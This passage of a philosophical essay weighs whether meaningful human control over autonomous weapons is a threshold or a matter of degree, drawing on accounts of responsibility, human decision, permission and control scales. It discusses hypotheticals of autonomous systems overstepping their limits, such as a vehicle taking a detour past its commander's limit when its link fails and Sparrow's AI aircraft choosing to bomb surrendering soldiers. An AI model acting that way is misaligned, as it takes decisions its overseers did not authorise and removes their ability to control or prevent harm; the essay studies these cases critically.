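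In variant B, the operator has 500 square kilometres to watch and might notice the refugees three times out of ten. If the unreliable link transmits the recall half the time, the system responds correctly in only 15 per cent of these situations. The figures are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would put B ahead, so A is clearly better at tracking. We can't determine from the definition whether 90 per cent is sufficient, or whether 15 per cent ever could be.

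A bad link matters much less if the 500 square kilometres are open sea containing only enemy warships, because there will hardly ever be a reason to recall the munition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about the surroundings of automated cars. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane and never meets one.

A meets the tracing condition if the operator knows how the munition works and expects to answer for the strike. B can also meet that condition, even if it fails tracking, as long as its commander knows that the munition will strike anything with a matching signal, including a weather station's radar, and accepts the blame for that. B fails both conditions if the commander wrongly believes that the munition can recognise weather radars, and the programmers who know better don't feel responsible.

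In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander deliberately uses a weapon that can't comply with the law to carry out an unlawful attack. They hold that this weapon meets both conditions, since its behavior fits the commander's (bad) reasons. Strangely, the same reasoning implies that B would be under meaningful human control if its commander didn't care about refugees, but might not be if the commander wanted to spare them.

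They can reply that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for using a weapon well, and that the callous commander is at least plainly to blame. Their definition also allows them to say that the relevant reasons are those of the law, whatever the commander thinks. But then the weapon in their example would fail the tracking condition after all.

### Four properties for engineers

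Engineers can't do much with an instruction to track moral reasons, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, looked for properties that designers can work on. The group, which is at Delft University of Technology and includes van den Hoven, illustrates these properties with automated cars and hiring software rather than weapons.

1. The system has an explicit domain of use, and the AI stays within it. Car makers already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. The group adds what the system ought to do, in the way that a hammer can injure someone but ought to be used only on nails.
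2. People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is in control and the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering.
3. People have the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility. Their ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. A manager who may overrule hiring software but simply signs off its recommendations has the authority without really exercising control.
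4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with human decisions. Those who make such decisions know that they are responsible for them, and investigators can later work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call each property "non-binary" and think that improving any of them leads to more meaningful control. But they also consider all four necessary, so they believe a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control.

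Requiring all four properties is compatible with the degree view, though it may sound like a threshold. Suppose we score each property from 0 to 1 and multiply the four scores. The result is 0 if any property is entirely missing. As long as none is missing, every improvement raises the result, however low it was. A property can therefore be necessary even if there is no level above zero at which control starts to matter. The group treats how much is sufficient as a separate question, which it thinks requires a thorough analysis of the particular context.

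### From control to command

More recent definitions keep many of these conditions but disagree about when a human must decide. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines meaningful human control as requiring that people understand the AI's decisions, can intervene in them, and remain traceable as the ones responsible. The authority people must keep depends on the risk. For routine tasks such as entering data, the AI may decide alone. For moderate risks, it may propose decisions under human supervision. For high risks, where Liu and Xu include surgical robots and the deployment of autonomous weapons, the AI may only support a human who makes the final decision.

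The requirement rises in steps, and the highest step is a yes-or-no question of whether a human makes the final decision. For weapons, the answer depends on what counts as the final decision. If it is the decision to release the munition, a human makes it in both A and B. If it is the decision to strike a particular radar at a particular moment, the human has a chance to stop the strike in A and perhaps in B, but neither variant requires human approval before the munition strikes.

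In *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and colleagues want to give up the word "control". They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions". The operator must have enough knowledge and time to step in, but doesn't have to steer the system remotely. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them in this way. Direct control needs communication links that an enemy can jam, and it loses the speed that made the systems attractive.

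One proposal models the relationship between commander and machine on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the method to them. The machine would act on its own within the commander's intent, which covers the purpose, the outline of the method and the desired result, along with any limits. It could also divide its task and pass parts to other machines.

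Their objection works only against control in this narrow sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly deny that control requires a person close to the event in space or time, so a machine that reliably carried out a commander's intent could well meet the tracking condition. To that extent, the disagreement is about what "control" means. The two accounts do differ over responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability largely with the military unit, while tracing requires at least one particular person who understands both the machine and their own responsibility. Roff and Moyes would presumably also object to a weapon that passed new attacks on to other weapons without a new human order.

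Hepworth and colleagues illustrate command with a fictional story about an unmanned vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and instructs the vehicle to report back if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards because it served the purpose of saving the soldier.

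The vehicle's decision seems sensible, but it shows that a limit constrains a machine less when the machine may set it aside to serve the larger aim. An officer can approve a detour after the fact, but approving a strike on the wrong building afterwards does nothing for the people inside. If the munition in B could extend its search area whenever the link failed, no one could tell from the commander's boundary where it might strike.

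Kate Devitt had used the phrase earlier, for a different model, in a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. Devitt suggests that commanders could write advance control directives for autonomous systems, just as patients can write advance care directives for doctors to follow once the patients can no longer decide. The commanders would first study the system in simulation, slowing down weapons that react too fast for people to follow and speeding up missions so slow that people stop paying attention. They would then do the careful thinking before the operation, without time pressure.

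This could help a lot with tracing, because the people who signed the directive would know the system well and know that they had to answer for it. It helps less with tracking. A directive can prohibit the munition in B from striking if refugees are near the radar, but the munition detects only radar signals. If refugees arrive in the fifth hour and the link is down, the munition cannot follow that instruction.

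## Arguments for a threshold from responsibility, human decision and permission

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a minimum for human control but do not argue that control below it is worthless. To show that it is worthless, defenders of the threshold view must identify something that control secures and that does not come in degrees. They could appeal to responsibility for a death, the decision to kill, or whether the attack was permissible.

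### Someone to answer for the dead

The argument from responsibility goes:

1. Control over an attack is meaningful when, and only when, it makes someone responsible for the result.
2. A person either is responsible for a result or isn't.
3. Therefore control is meaningful from a certain point on, and below that point it isn't meaningful at all.

The best-known argument for linking control to responsibility is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them.

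Sparrow then imagines that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and asks whom we should put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience makes choices they couldn't predict or control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for targets the machine really chose for itself. We could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold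 responsible the responsibility gap.

This account includes both degrees of responsibility and a threshold. The more autonomous a machine is, the less its commander should answer for it, and "at some point" it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible at all. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control them but understand too little to bear the responsibility themselves. The range of these in-between cases is "fuzzy at both the upper and lower ends", but this vagueness doesn't refute the threshold view.

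However, the machines Sparrow worries about are much more independent than the munition in the radar case. He thinks fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical questions, so the commander in variant B would presumably be responsible for a wrong strike just as a gunner would. If responsibility is all that matters, even B may involve enough control.

Responsibility is probably not the only reason human control matters. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) list it as one of three purposes of control, along with providing a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Suppose an army forces a captured technician to watch a drone's camera feed and cancel the strike if children appear. We might not hold the technician responsible if the strike went wrong, but the technician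 could still save the children by cancelling it. So the argument can establish a threshold only for the part of control's value that comes from responsibility.

There may also be ways to make someone responsible without giving anyone more control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. The relatives would then know who was responsible, but that person would be no more able to prevent a death. The argument therefore has to be that control itself makes someone responsible.

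### More or less to blame

The claim that people either are or aren't responsible seems too simple. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe two friends who each promise to pick you up at the airport and don't come. Marcia was too depressed to get herself off the couch. Thomas was watching one of his favourite films. Both are responsible, but Thomas seems more so.

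Coates and Swenson explain the difference by building on guidance control, the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. They argue that a person is more responsible when a smaller change would have led them to act on a good reason, in this case a reason to leave the house. Marcia would have left if her flat had been on fire or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars, whereas Thomas would have needed only a slightly less lazy mood or a different television programme.

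People also differ in how well they recognise reasons. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each robbed a shop. Neither would have done so if they had noticed a security camera, so they seem equally ready to act on a reason once they see it. But a 14-year-old has a weaker grasp of moral reasons, so Coates and Swenson consider Alexandra less responsible.

The same comparisons apply to operators. Suppose two operators each approve a strike on a van that turns out to be carrying a family. The first had ten minutes of video and would have refused if the picture had been a little sharper. The second had five seconds and a label, and would have refused only if the label had read "ambulance". On this account, the first operator is more responsible. Coates and Swenson add that responsibility may also vary with what the person knew, which would widen the difference.

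Defenders of the threshold view can reply that whether someone is open to blame at all is a different question from how much blame they deserve. Similarly, a court has to establish that a defendant is fit to stand trial before it can consider a sentence, and the fact that sentences vary in length doesn't show that fitness comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza draw this distinction, treating responsibility as a status that people either have or lack and blameworthiness as a matter of degree. Coates and Swenson disagree with them about the word "responsibility", but they too keep a minimum that a person must meet to be responsible to any degree.

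This reply seems right, but the minimum may be very low. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for acting on reasons is so loose that it is barely above zero. Their requirement for recognising reasons is stricter. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket, but sees nothing wrong with a price of $1,001 or $5,000, has recognised one reason without understanding it. Similarly, an operator who would spare a yellow school bus but not the same bus painted white is somewhat sensitive to reasons, but not enough to be responsible.

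So the argument does support a threshold, but more control still matters above it. If investigators tell a grieving family that the person responsible was a frightened recruit who had five seconds to decide, the family has an answer of sorts, but a much worse one than if that person had understood the situation and had time to think.

### A human decision to kill

The argument from human decision is about what the attacker owes the victim:

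1. Killing someone whom no human decided to kill wrongs that person, even if the attack is otherwise lawful.
2. Either a human decided to kill the person or no human did.
3. Control is meaningful only if it includes such a decision, so it has a threshold.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, wants a treaty to rest on a principle of this kind, requiring an "informed and considered human decision" about the lives taken in each use of force. His model is a court of law, where defendants have a right to question a rule and whether it fits their case, and to appeal to human understanding. Software would deny them this even if it reached better verdicts on average, so Asaro thinks no level of performance could make it an acceptable replacement for a human. The laws of war likewise require people to deliberate about the lives at stake, and Asaro argues that a machine's calculation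 can't fulfill that duty.

The comparison with courts is somewhat strained, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing from a human gunner either. Human Rights Watch instead objects on grounds of dignity, arguing that autonomous weapons would rely on algorithms that reduce people to data points.

In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a different explanation of what the victim loses. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the laws of war better than people do, and still object to them. They doubt that views like Asaro's identify the relevant difference. Humans also make decisions when programmers build a weapon to attack only lawful targets and a commander deploys it, so Shany and Shereshevsky ask what morally distinguishes these decisions from a soldier's on the battlefield.

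They answer that a soldier can decide not to fire. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them. Shany and Shereshevsky take an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could lawfully have shot him, and a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have done so, but Orwell didn't feel like shooting a man who was so visibly a fellow creature.

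Shany and Shereshevsky think that a soldier's ability to choose matters even if the motive is a whim, because it keeps the outcome open and the person under attack can still hope. Without it, an army might use all the force that the law permits, all the time. This is not quite an argument from compassion, which would also have to account for soldiers' anger and cruelty.

In variant C, the operator has five seconds to approve each strike on the basis of a label. This meets Shany and Shereshevsky's version of the threshold but not Asaro's. Asaro requires a human in the decision, but also requires that person to have enough time, training and information. Someone who approves a stream of targets in a hurry, Asaro writes, "may be no better than an automaton". For Shany and Shereshevsky, the formal ability to refuse is enough, even if the operator nearly always defers to the machine. They point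 out that we hold soldiers criminally responsible even though they too act under heavy pressure.

This is a problem for the claim that a decision was either made or not. Asaro's considered decision is plausibly something we owe to a person we kill, but consideration is a matter of degree, since an operator can think for five seconds or for ten minutes. The formal ability to refuse is much closer to all or nothing, but it doesn't seem worth much when the operator has no idea whom the weapon is about to hit. The person at Article 36's fire button would also meet a threshold based on that ability.

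Hope also comes in degrees. The man in Orwell's story has a better chance if the soldier can see his trousers than if the soldier sees only a dot on a screen. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross uses the language of degree. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* objects that leaving such decisions to machines "diminishes" the users' moral agency and the victims' dignity, which is weaker than saying it destroys them.

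### Deciding on a class of targets

The argument is harder to apply when a human decides to attack a whole class of targets, as normally happens with autonomous weapons. According to a 2026 position paper by the ICRC, "generalized target profiles" and signals from the surroundings trigger the strikes, so the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports a real case from about two years earlier, when a swarm of ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. AI identified the targets. The drones' maker said that they launch the swarm knowing that "everything will be dead" in the selected area.

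Whether a human decided to kill those two soldiers depends on how specific the decision has to be. Somebody decided that everyone in the field should die, including these two. If that is enough, nearly every autonomous weapon passes the test, because somebody always chooses a class of targets. If a human has to decide about each particular person, nobody decided to kill these two, but an ordinary artillery barrage fails the test too, since the gunners often don't know who is in the trench.

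*Robots and Respect* (2016) makes a general objection of this sort in reply to a later article by Sparrow, which argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to show respect for enemy combatants. The reply maintains that this difference is an illusion and so can't justify treating the two kinds of weapon differently.

One reply is that a gunner at least chooses where and when the shell lands, whereas an autonomous weapon may determine both, leaving humans only "in the wider decision-making loop" (Heyns, 2017). This difference is real but one of degree. A shell lands within about a minute, the munition in variant B searches for six hours, and other weapons could take any time in between. The class of targets can also narrow step by step, from any soldier in the province to any soldier in this field, and then to the officer who leaves a certain house at nine each morning. By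 the last step a human has plainly decided to kill a particular person, but no step stands out as the first at which this is true.

Shany and Shereshevsky can avoid the series by asking whether a human could still have held fire once the particular target came into view. If nobody could intervene after the launch at Bakhmut, the swarm fails this test however small the field was. The test is fairly clear for drones, but it is unclear why a gunner should pass it, because he can't call back a shell when somebody runs into view with his hands up. Perhaps the gunner's last chance to refuse comes close enough to the moment of impact, but how close is close enough is again a matter of degree.

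A second case reported by Castellanos-Jankiewicz shows that the first premise is too broad. In July 2026, Russian operators programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region. The drone, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building, exploded near sheltering civilians and killed three of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true, but a pilot whose bomb misses a fuel tank hasn't decided to kill the people it hits either. The premise must therefore cover only people whom a weapon selects as targets. Otherwise it implies that every accidental death in war is wrong for the same reason.

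With this restriction, the argument has little to do with the radars themselves. It fits the position of *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and strict limits on the rest.

### What tips the balance

The argument from permission doesn't depend on any particular purpose of control:

1. Every attack is either permitted or forbidden.
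2. If two attacks differ only in how much control a human has, and only one of them is permitted, the difference in control tipped the balance.
3. Therefore there is a point at which control becomes meaningful.

We can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. If you pour sand onto one side of a pair of scales, some grain will tip them, but that grain weighs no more than the others and tips the scales because of everything already on them.

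Suppose that equal increases in control have equal moral worth, as on the straight scale. An attack is permitted if its military advantage minus the expected civilian harm is at least 10 × (1 − c), where c is the amount of control. The term 10 × (1 − c) is the seriousness of the objection to missing control. The numbers below are invented, and real commanders can't measure advantage and harm in the same units.

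| Attack | Advantage | Civilian harm | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on a ship at sea | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Strike on a radar on an empty hill | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Strike on a radar next to a block of flats | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |

Each attack becomes permissible at an exact level of control, but control matters below that level too. For the radar next to the flats, raising control from 0.2 to 0.3 adds exactly as much value as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, though only the second increase makes the attack permissible. If the people in the flats leave, the harm falls to 1 and the level required drops to 0.3, but the value of control stays the same.

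Defenders of the threshold view can answer that some requirements are not weighed against other considerations. Under the principle of distinction, for example, no military advantage justifies aiming at civilians. If a minimum of human control is a requirement of this kind, the tipping point can't fall below that minimum, however much good the attack would do.

But then they have to show that control is such a requirement, and they can't do that just by pointing out that attacks are either permitted or forbidden. They would have to go back to responsibility or to human decision. Sparrow claims that having someone to hold responsible is a necessary condition of fighting justly, and Asaro rejects automated killing however well the machine performs. Shany and Shereshevsky give heavy weight to the absence of human choice, but they accept that other considerations could override this objection,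 especially if autonomous weapons did dramatically better than humans and greatly reduced suffering. A state would have to make a strong case for overriding it, for instance when it reviews a new weapon.

Some philosophers deny that a lack of human control has any weight in principle. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* interprets Sparrow's argument as a case for "pro tanto" impermissibility, meaning a reason against autonomous weapons that other reasons could outweigh, and rejects it. If that is correct, a lack of control would count against an attack only through its effects, such as more civilian deaths.

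### Which shapes the arguments support

If the argument from responsibility succeeds, it supports a floor, probably with a jump. Control that makes nobody responsible is worth nothing for this purpose. Once somebody is responsible, there is already some value in the victims' relatives having a person who must answer to them. More control makes that person more fully answerable. The argument would support a switch only if the person's degree of responsibility made no difference.

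The argument from human decision supports the switch if only the formal ability to refuse matters, as Shany and Shereshevsky hold. The switch would then flip at a very low level of control, since the operator in variant C is already above that level. Asaro's considered decision fits a floor with a jump better, because a hasty decision may count as one while a careful decision is worth more.

The argument from permission does not support any one of the four shapes over the others. Even the straight scale has a point at which an attack becomes permissible, and that point depends on the target, the surroundings and the people nearby.

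## Scales of control and thresholds that move with context

If the amount of control an attack requires depends on the target and its surroundings, commanders and lawyers need a way to describe how much control there is. Researchers have proposed several scales for this. Some also set a threshold on the scale, and Amoroso and Tamburrini vary that threshold with the kind of attack.

### Five levels

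In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) adapts research on how people supervise machines into a five-level scale. The human has the largest role at level 1.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
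| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without any human part | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which people use to ride a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which they use to make difficult decisions. Stress and hurry disrupt deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is bad for judging targets because it ignores ambiguity and missing evidence. Someone relying on it may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or assume that a man firing a gun is hostile without noticing the wolf that is after his goats.

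People reasoning quickly also tend to accept whatever a computer suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This is Sharkey's main objection to level 3. In an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight, and those who only had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

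Sharkey therefore sets a threshold on a scale, in the middle of level 2. An operator who always takes the first target on a ranked list is at level 2 but hardly deliberates. An operator at level 3 with ten minutes of video for each target may deliberate more than one at level 2 who has a minute to choose among forty targets. The experiment suggests that people find it harder to think for themselves after a machine has made a suggestion, but not that they are unable to.

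Sharkey's levels describe how human and machine divide the work, but he judges them by how well the human thinks. He ends with five necessary conditions that don't mention the levels: full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active thinking, enough time to deliberate, and a quick way to call off the attack. These conditions seem a better guide than the levels, although Horowitz and Scharre's objection that no soldier has ever had full awareness applies to them too.

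### Unpredictable weapons

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, gives circumstances a much larger role. Some weapons can learn from what they encounter and adjust their own behaviour, which makes them harder to predict. Miller argues that "control is a matter of degree", and that this unpredictability reduces human control without necessarily ending it. A driver has less control over a car on a wet road than on a dry one, but still has some.

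Opponents of these weapons should therefore argue that the remaining control is too little to be morally acceptable. In Miller's view, whether they are right depends on the weapon and the circumstances in which it is used. An army can stop the weapon from learning during a mission, which makes it more predictable. The weapon may carry only a small charge and fly only a few kilometres, or the fighting may take place in trenches in an area that civilians left long ago. Miller also considers the stakes, such as whether a country is fighting for its existence, but regards this factor as more problematic.

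The point about unpredictability seems right. But if "meaningful" just means "morally acceptable", states can't use the phrase to find out which weapons are acceptable, because they would have to know that already. The stakes are a doubtful factor too, since they don't change what an operator knows or can prevent. A country fighting for survival may be justified in using a weapon it barely controls, just as a dying patient may be justified in taking an untested drug, but its situation doesn't give it any more control over the weapon.

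Although control comes in degrees, Miller wants to prohibit one category outright: weapons "out of the loop", which no human can override once they are active. Weapons "on the loop", which strike unless a human overrides them, may be acceptable in some of these situations:

- The operator has enough time and information to judge each target.
- So many attackers arrive at once that the operator can only decide whether to start or stop the defence as a whole. No civilians are in the area, but the weapon might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's.
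- There is a single attacker, with civilians close by. The operator could physically stop the weapon but has no time to judge whether to do so, and if the attacker gets through, it will kill a very large number of civilians.

Miller treats the last two as dilemmas in which using the weapon could be justified. With the single attacker, however, the override is close to a formality. It would usefully let somebody shut down a malfunctioning weapon, but it wouldn't let anyone make an informed decision about this attack. The prohibition would cover an identical weapon without the override, even though its operator would understand just as much about the strike.

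Armies have a reason to design weapons without an override, because an enemy can jam the link the override depends on. Miller, who finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design such a weapon, therefore understates how much the prohibition would disadvantage armies.

### Near and distant reasons

On Sharkey's scale, human control falls as the machine takes over more of the work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, argue that this is not always so. They start from the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and use it to assess the degree of control rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

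Their scale orders reasons by how directly they affect what the system does. For a car, the nearest reasons are the driver's intentions to brake or to turn right. The plan to go home is more distant, and traffic laws and the values of a society are more distant still. Distant reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect the car through the nearer ones. For example, the driver intends each turn as part of the plan to go home.

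Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his nearest reasons. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car couldn't act on that intention. It neither detected the lorry nor slowed down by itself when he failed to react to its warnings. A more capable automatic system would have done more of what he wanted, and in this sense more automation would have meant more human control.

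The same can happen with weapons. One munition might be unable to recognise people and need an operator's approval for each strike, while another picks its own targets but breaks off whenever it detects people nearby. Sharkey's scale places the first at level 3 and the second at level 5. Yet the second may respond much better to the reasons that matter most, especially if the first munition's operator is in a hurry. The two scales would then differ on which weapon is under more control.

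However, the ordering of reasons shows only which of two reasons is nearer. It does not measure control, because it does not show how reliably the system responds to either reason or which should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule under which the system follows the nearest reason unless that reason conflicts with a more distant one. In their example, a driver wants to pass an accident, but his car takes over and pulls in because the law obliges him to help.

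This rule could work badly in war. Suppose Orwell had been operating such a weapon and his commander planned to kill everyone in the enemy trench. Orwell's reluctance to shoot the man holding up his trousers would be a near reason and the commander's plan a more distant one, so the weapon would fire. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration and leave open which reasons a system should track. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that this question must be answered, because a system that tracks the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. If so, whether a reason is good matters much more than its position on the scale.

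### Ranks without distances

Levels numbered from 1 to 5 give only an order, so we can't assume that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the same point about their own scale, on which only the relative position of reasons counts. A Mars rover responds to a steering command about fourteen minutes late, but this delay doesn't change the relative position of the reasons.

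For this reason, we can't average levels. Suppose one army carries out half its strikes at level 1 and half at level 5, while another carries out all its strikes at level 3. The average is 3 for both, which seems to show that they exercise equal control. But any other numbers that keep the levels in the same order would be just as legitimate. Here are two such sets, in which a higher score means more control:

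| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mixed army's average | Level 3 army's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Second set | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 20 |

The level 3 army is ahead on the first set and behind on the second, and we have no reason, based on the levels alone, to prefer either set. An army can still report what share of its strikes were at level 2 or better, because that share depends only on the order of the levels.

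A defender of the degree view can call a step up the scale an improvement without measuring anything. But to call the improvement small, or to say that two weapons are nearly alike, they need to measure how far apart two points on the scale are, for example by the seconds an operator has for review.

### Arguments for the degree view

The simplest argument for the degree view is that we can easily compare amounts of control. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) observes that control over a projectile depends on how long a decision takes to have its effect and on what might change in the meantime. By this standard, a gunner whose shell lands within a minute has more control than someone who releases a munition to operate for six hours. We make such comparisons even when nobody has enough control. Giving operators ten seconds for each strike instead of five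 is an improvement, though ten seconds is still too little. The degree view easily explains why, because on that view every increase in control has some worth.

Someone can hold the degree view and still admit that some pairs of weapons are impossible to rank. Defenders of the threshold view therefore make a rather weak reply if they point out that the comparisons are not always easy, as the two munitions on which the scales disagreed show.

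Their better reply is that getting closer to a threshold is not the same as having part of what lies beyond it. A swimmer one metre under water is closer to the air than a swimmer ten metres down, but neither can breathe. The five extra seconds might likewise be valuable only as a step towards giving operators enough time. Whether this is right depends on the purpose of control. If the extra seconds let an operator notice a civilian once in a hundred strikes, they save lives even if the commander never adds any more, so the comparison with the swimmer fails. The comparison works better if the purpose is a considered decision to kill, since neither five seconds nor ten gives an operator time to consider much.

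Another argument is that nearly identical cases deserve nearly identical verdicts. It comes from a debate about consequentialism, the view that the morality of an action depends on how good its results are. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, points out that goodness comes in degrees and sees no reason why right and wrong should be all or nothing. *Degrees and Demands* (2025) finds this compelling. If only the best action is right, then a very slightly worse one is wrong. This seems arbitrary, and any lower cut-off has the same problem.

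The switch faces this objection because it gives no worth to control of 0.49 and full worth to control of 0.5. Treating two such similar operators so differently would seem wrong even if everyone knew exactly where the line was. The sorites paradox is a different problem, since it concerns where a word stops applying.

Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that there is nothing wrong with deriving an absolute such as rightness from something that comes in degrees. Lawlor also denies that the choice of a threshold must always be arbitrary. In Kolber's closet example, nobody would call the height of the top shelf an arbitrary standard for who is tall enough. Defenders of the switch would have to find something in warfare that sets a threshold as the shelf does.

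The floor without a jump avoids the problem because similar cases on either side of the threshold have similar worth. The argument therefore counts against jumps but not against thresholds in general.

Norcross also recognises a limit to the argument. In moral theories based on duties, an action is typically wrong because, for example, it breaks a promise or kills an innocent person, and we don't naturally think of these as matters of degree. For the same reason, the argument has little force if human control matters because somebody must be able to refuse to kill. It is stronger if control matters because it prevents mistakes.

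Finally, treating the standard as a switch gives an army no reason to exceed it. If its operators just meet the standard, better screens and longer review times would not make their control more valuable. This objection does not apply to a floor, above which more control can still be better. Even someone who accepts the switch can reply that the principle of precautions gives the army another reason to improve.

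The degree view has the opposite difficulty, because it gives a reason to improve control at every point on the scale but doesn't by itself require anyone to do so. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by Degrees*, accepts this for morality as a whole. In his view, utilitarianism at its most basic level ranks actions without requiring any of them, although ideas of right and wrong may still be useful when people apply it.

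### "Some control"

If every amount of control has some worth, a government can take credit for exercising even a very small amount. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, notes that "human control" could mean no more than pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon for its mission. Defenders of the degree view have to admit that even this control is worth something, which defenders of the threshold view can deny.

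Someone who holds the degree view concedes little by admitting that a weapon is under some human control. They can still say that the control is too slight for the attack in question, and how far it falls short. An inspector would likewise fail a car with worn brakes even though it has some braking power.

Governments can evade a threshold too, by claiming to be above a line that nobody has located. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes much of the failure of more than a dozen years of talks to states' insistence on using meaningful human control to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable killer robots. This suggests that the requirement's vagueness is a bigger problem than whether it takes the form of a line or a scale.

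Someone who worries about empty claims could also keep the scale and add a separate rule. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous control is human control* suggests that there may be value in setting a minimum level of human involvement separately from the question of control. One possible reason is that governments may go to war more readily once their own soldiers are out of danger. A minimum justified this way could be a good rule, but it wouldn't show at what point control becomes meaningful.

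### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one formula that fits every weapon. They discuss three policies of this kind:

- Boxed autonomy: people fix the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance, and the weapon does the rest. This corresponds to level 5.
- Supervised autonomy: the weapon selects and attacks, but a human watches and can override it. This corresponds to level 4.
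- Denied autonomy: the weapon may never select or attack targets by itself.

Confining a weapon to a box is of little use if civilians walk into it. The Israeli Harpy NG, a real counterpart of the munition in variant B of the radar case, patrols its area for several hours, and much can change in that time. Supervision encourages automation bias and becomes a formality as weapons get faster. Denied autonomy avoids these problems but would also forbid systems that hardly anyone objects to, such as Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets.

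According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, with every weapon a human should serve as a safeguard against malfunctions, a bearer of legal responsibility and the moral agent who makes decisions about people's lives. How much the human has to do to fill these roles varies with the weapon and its use.

They call their policy "differentiated and prudential". It is prudential because a strict default, level 1 or 2, applies to every weapon and use unless states agree on an exception. It is differentiated because states can agree on such exceptions, as long as each one specifies a level that still secures all three parts of the role.

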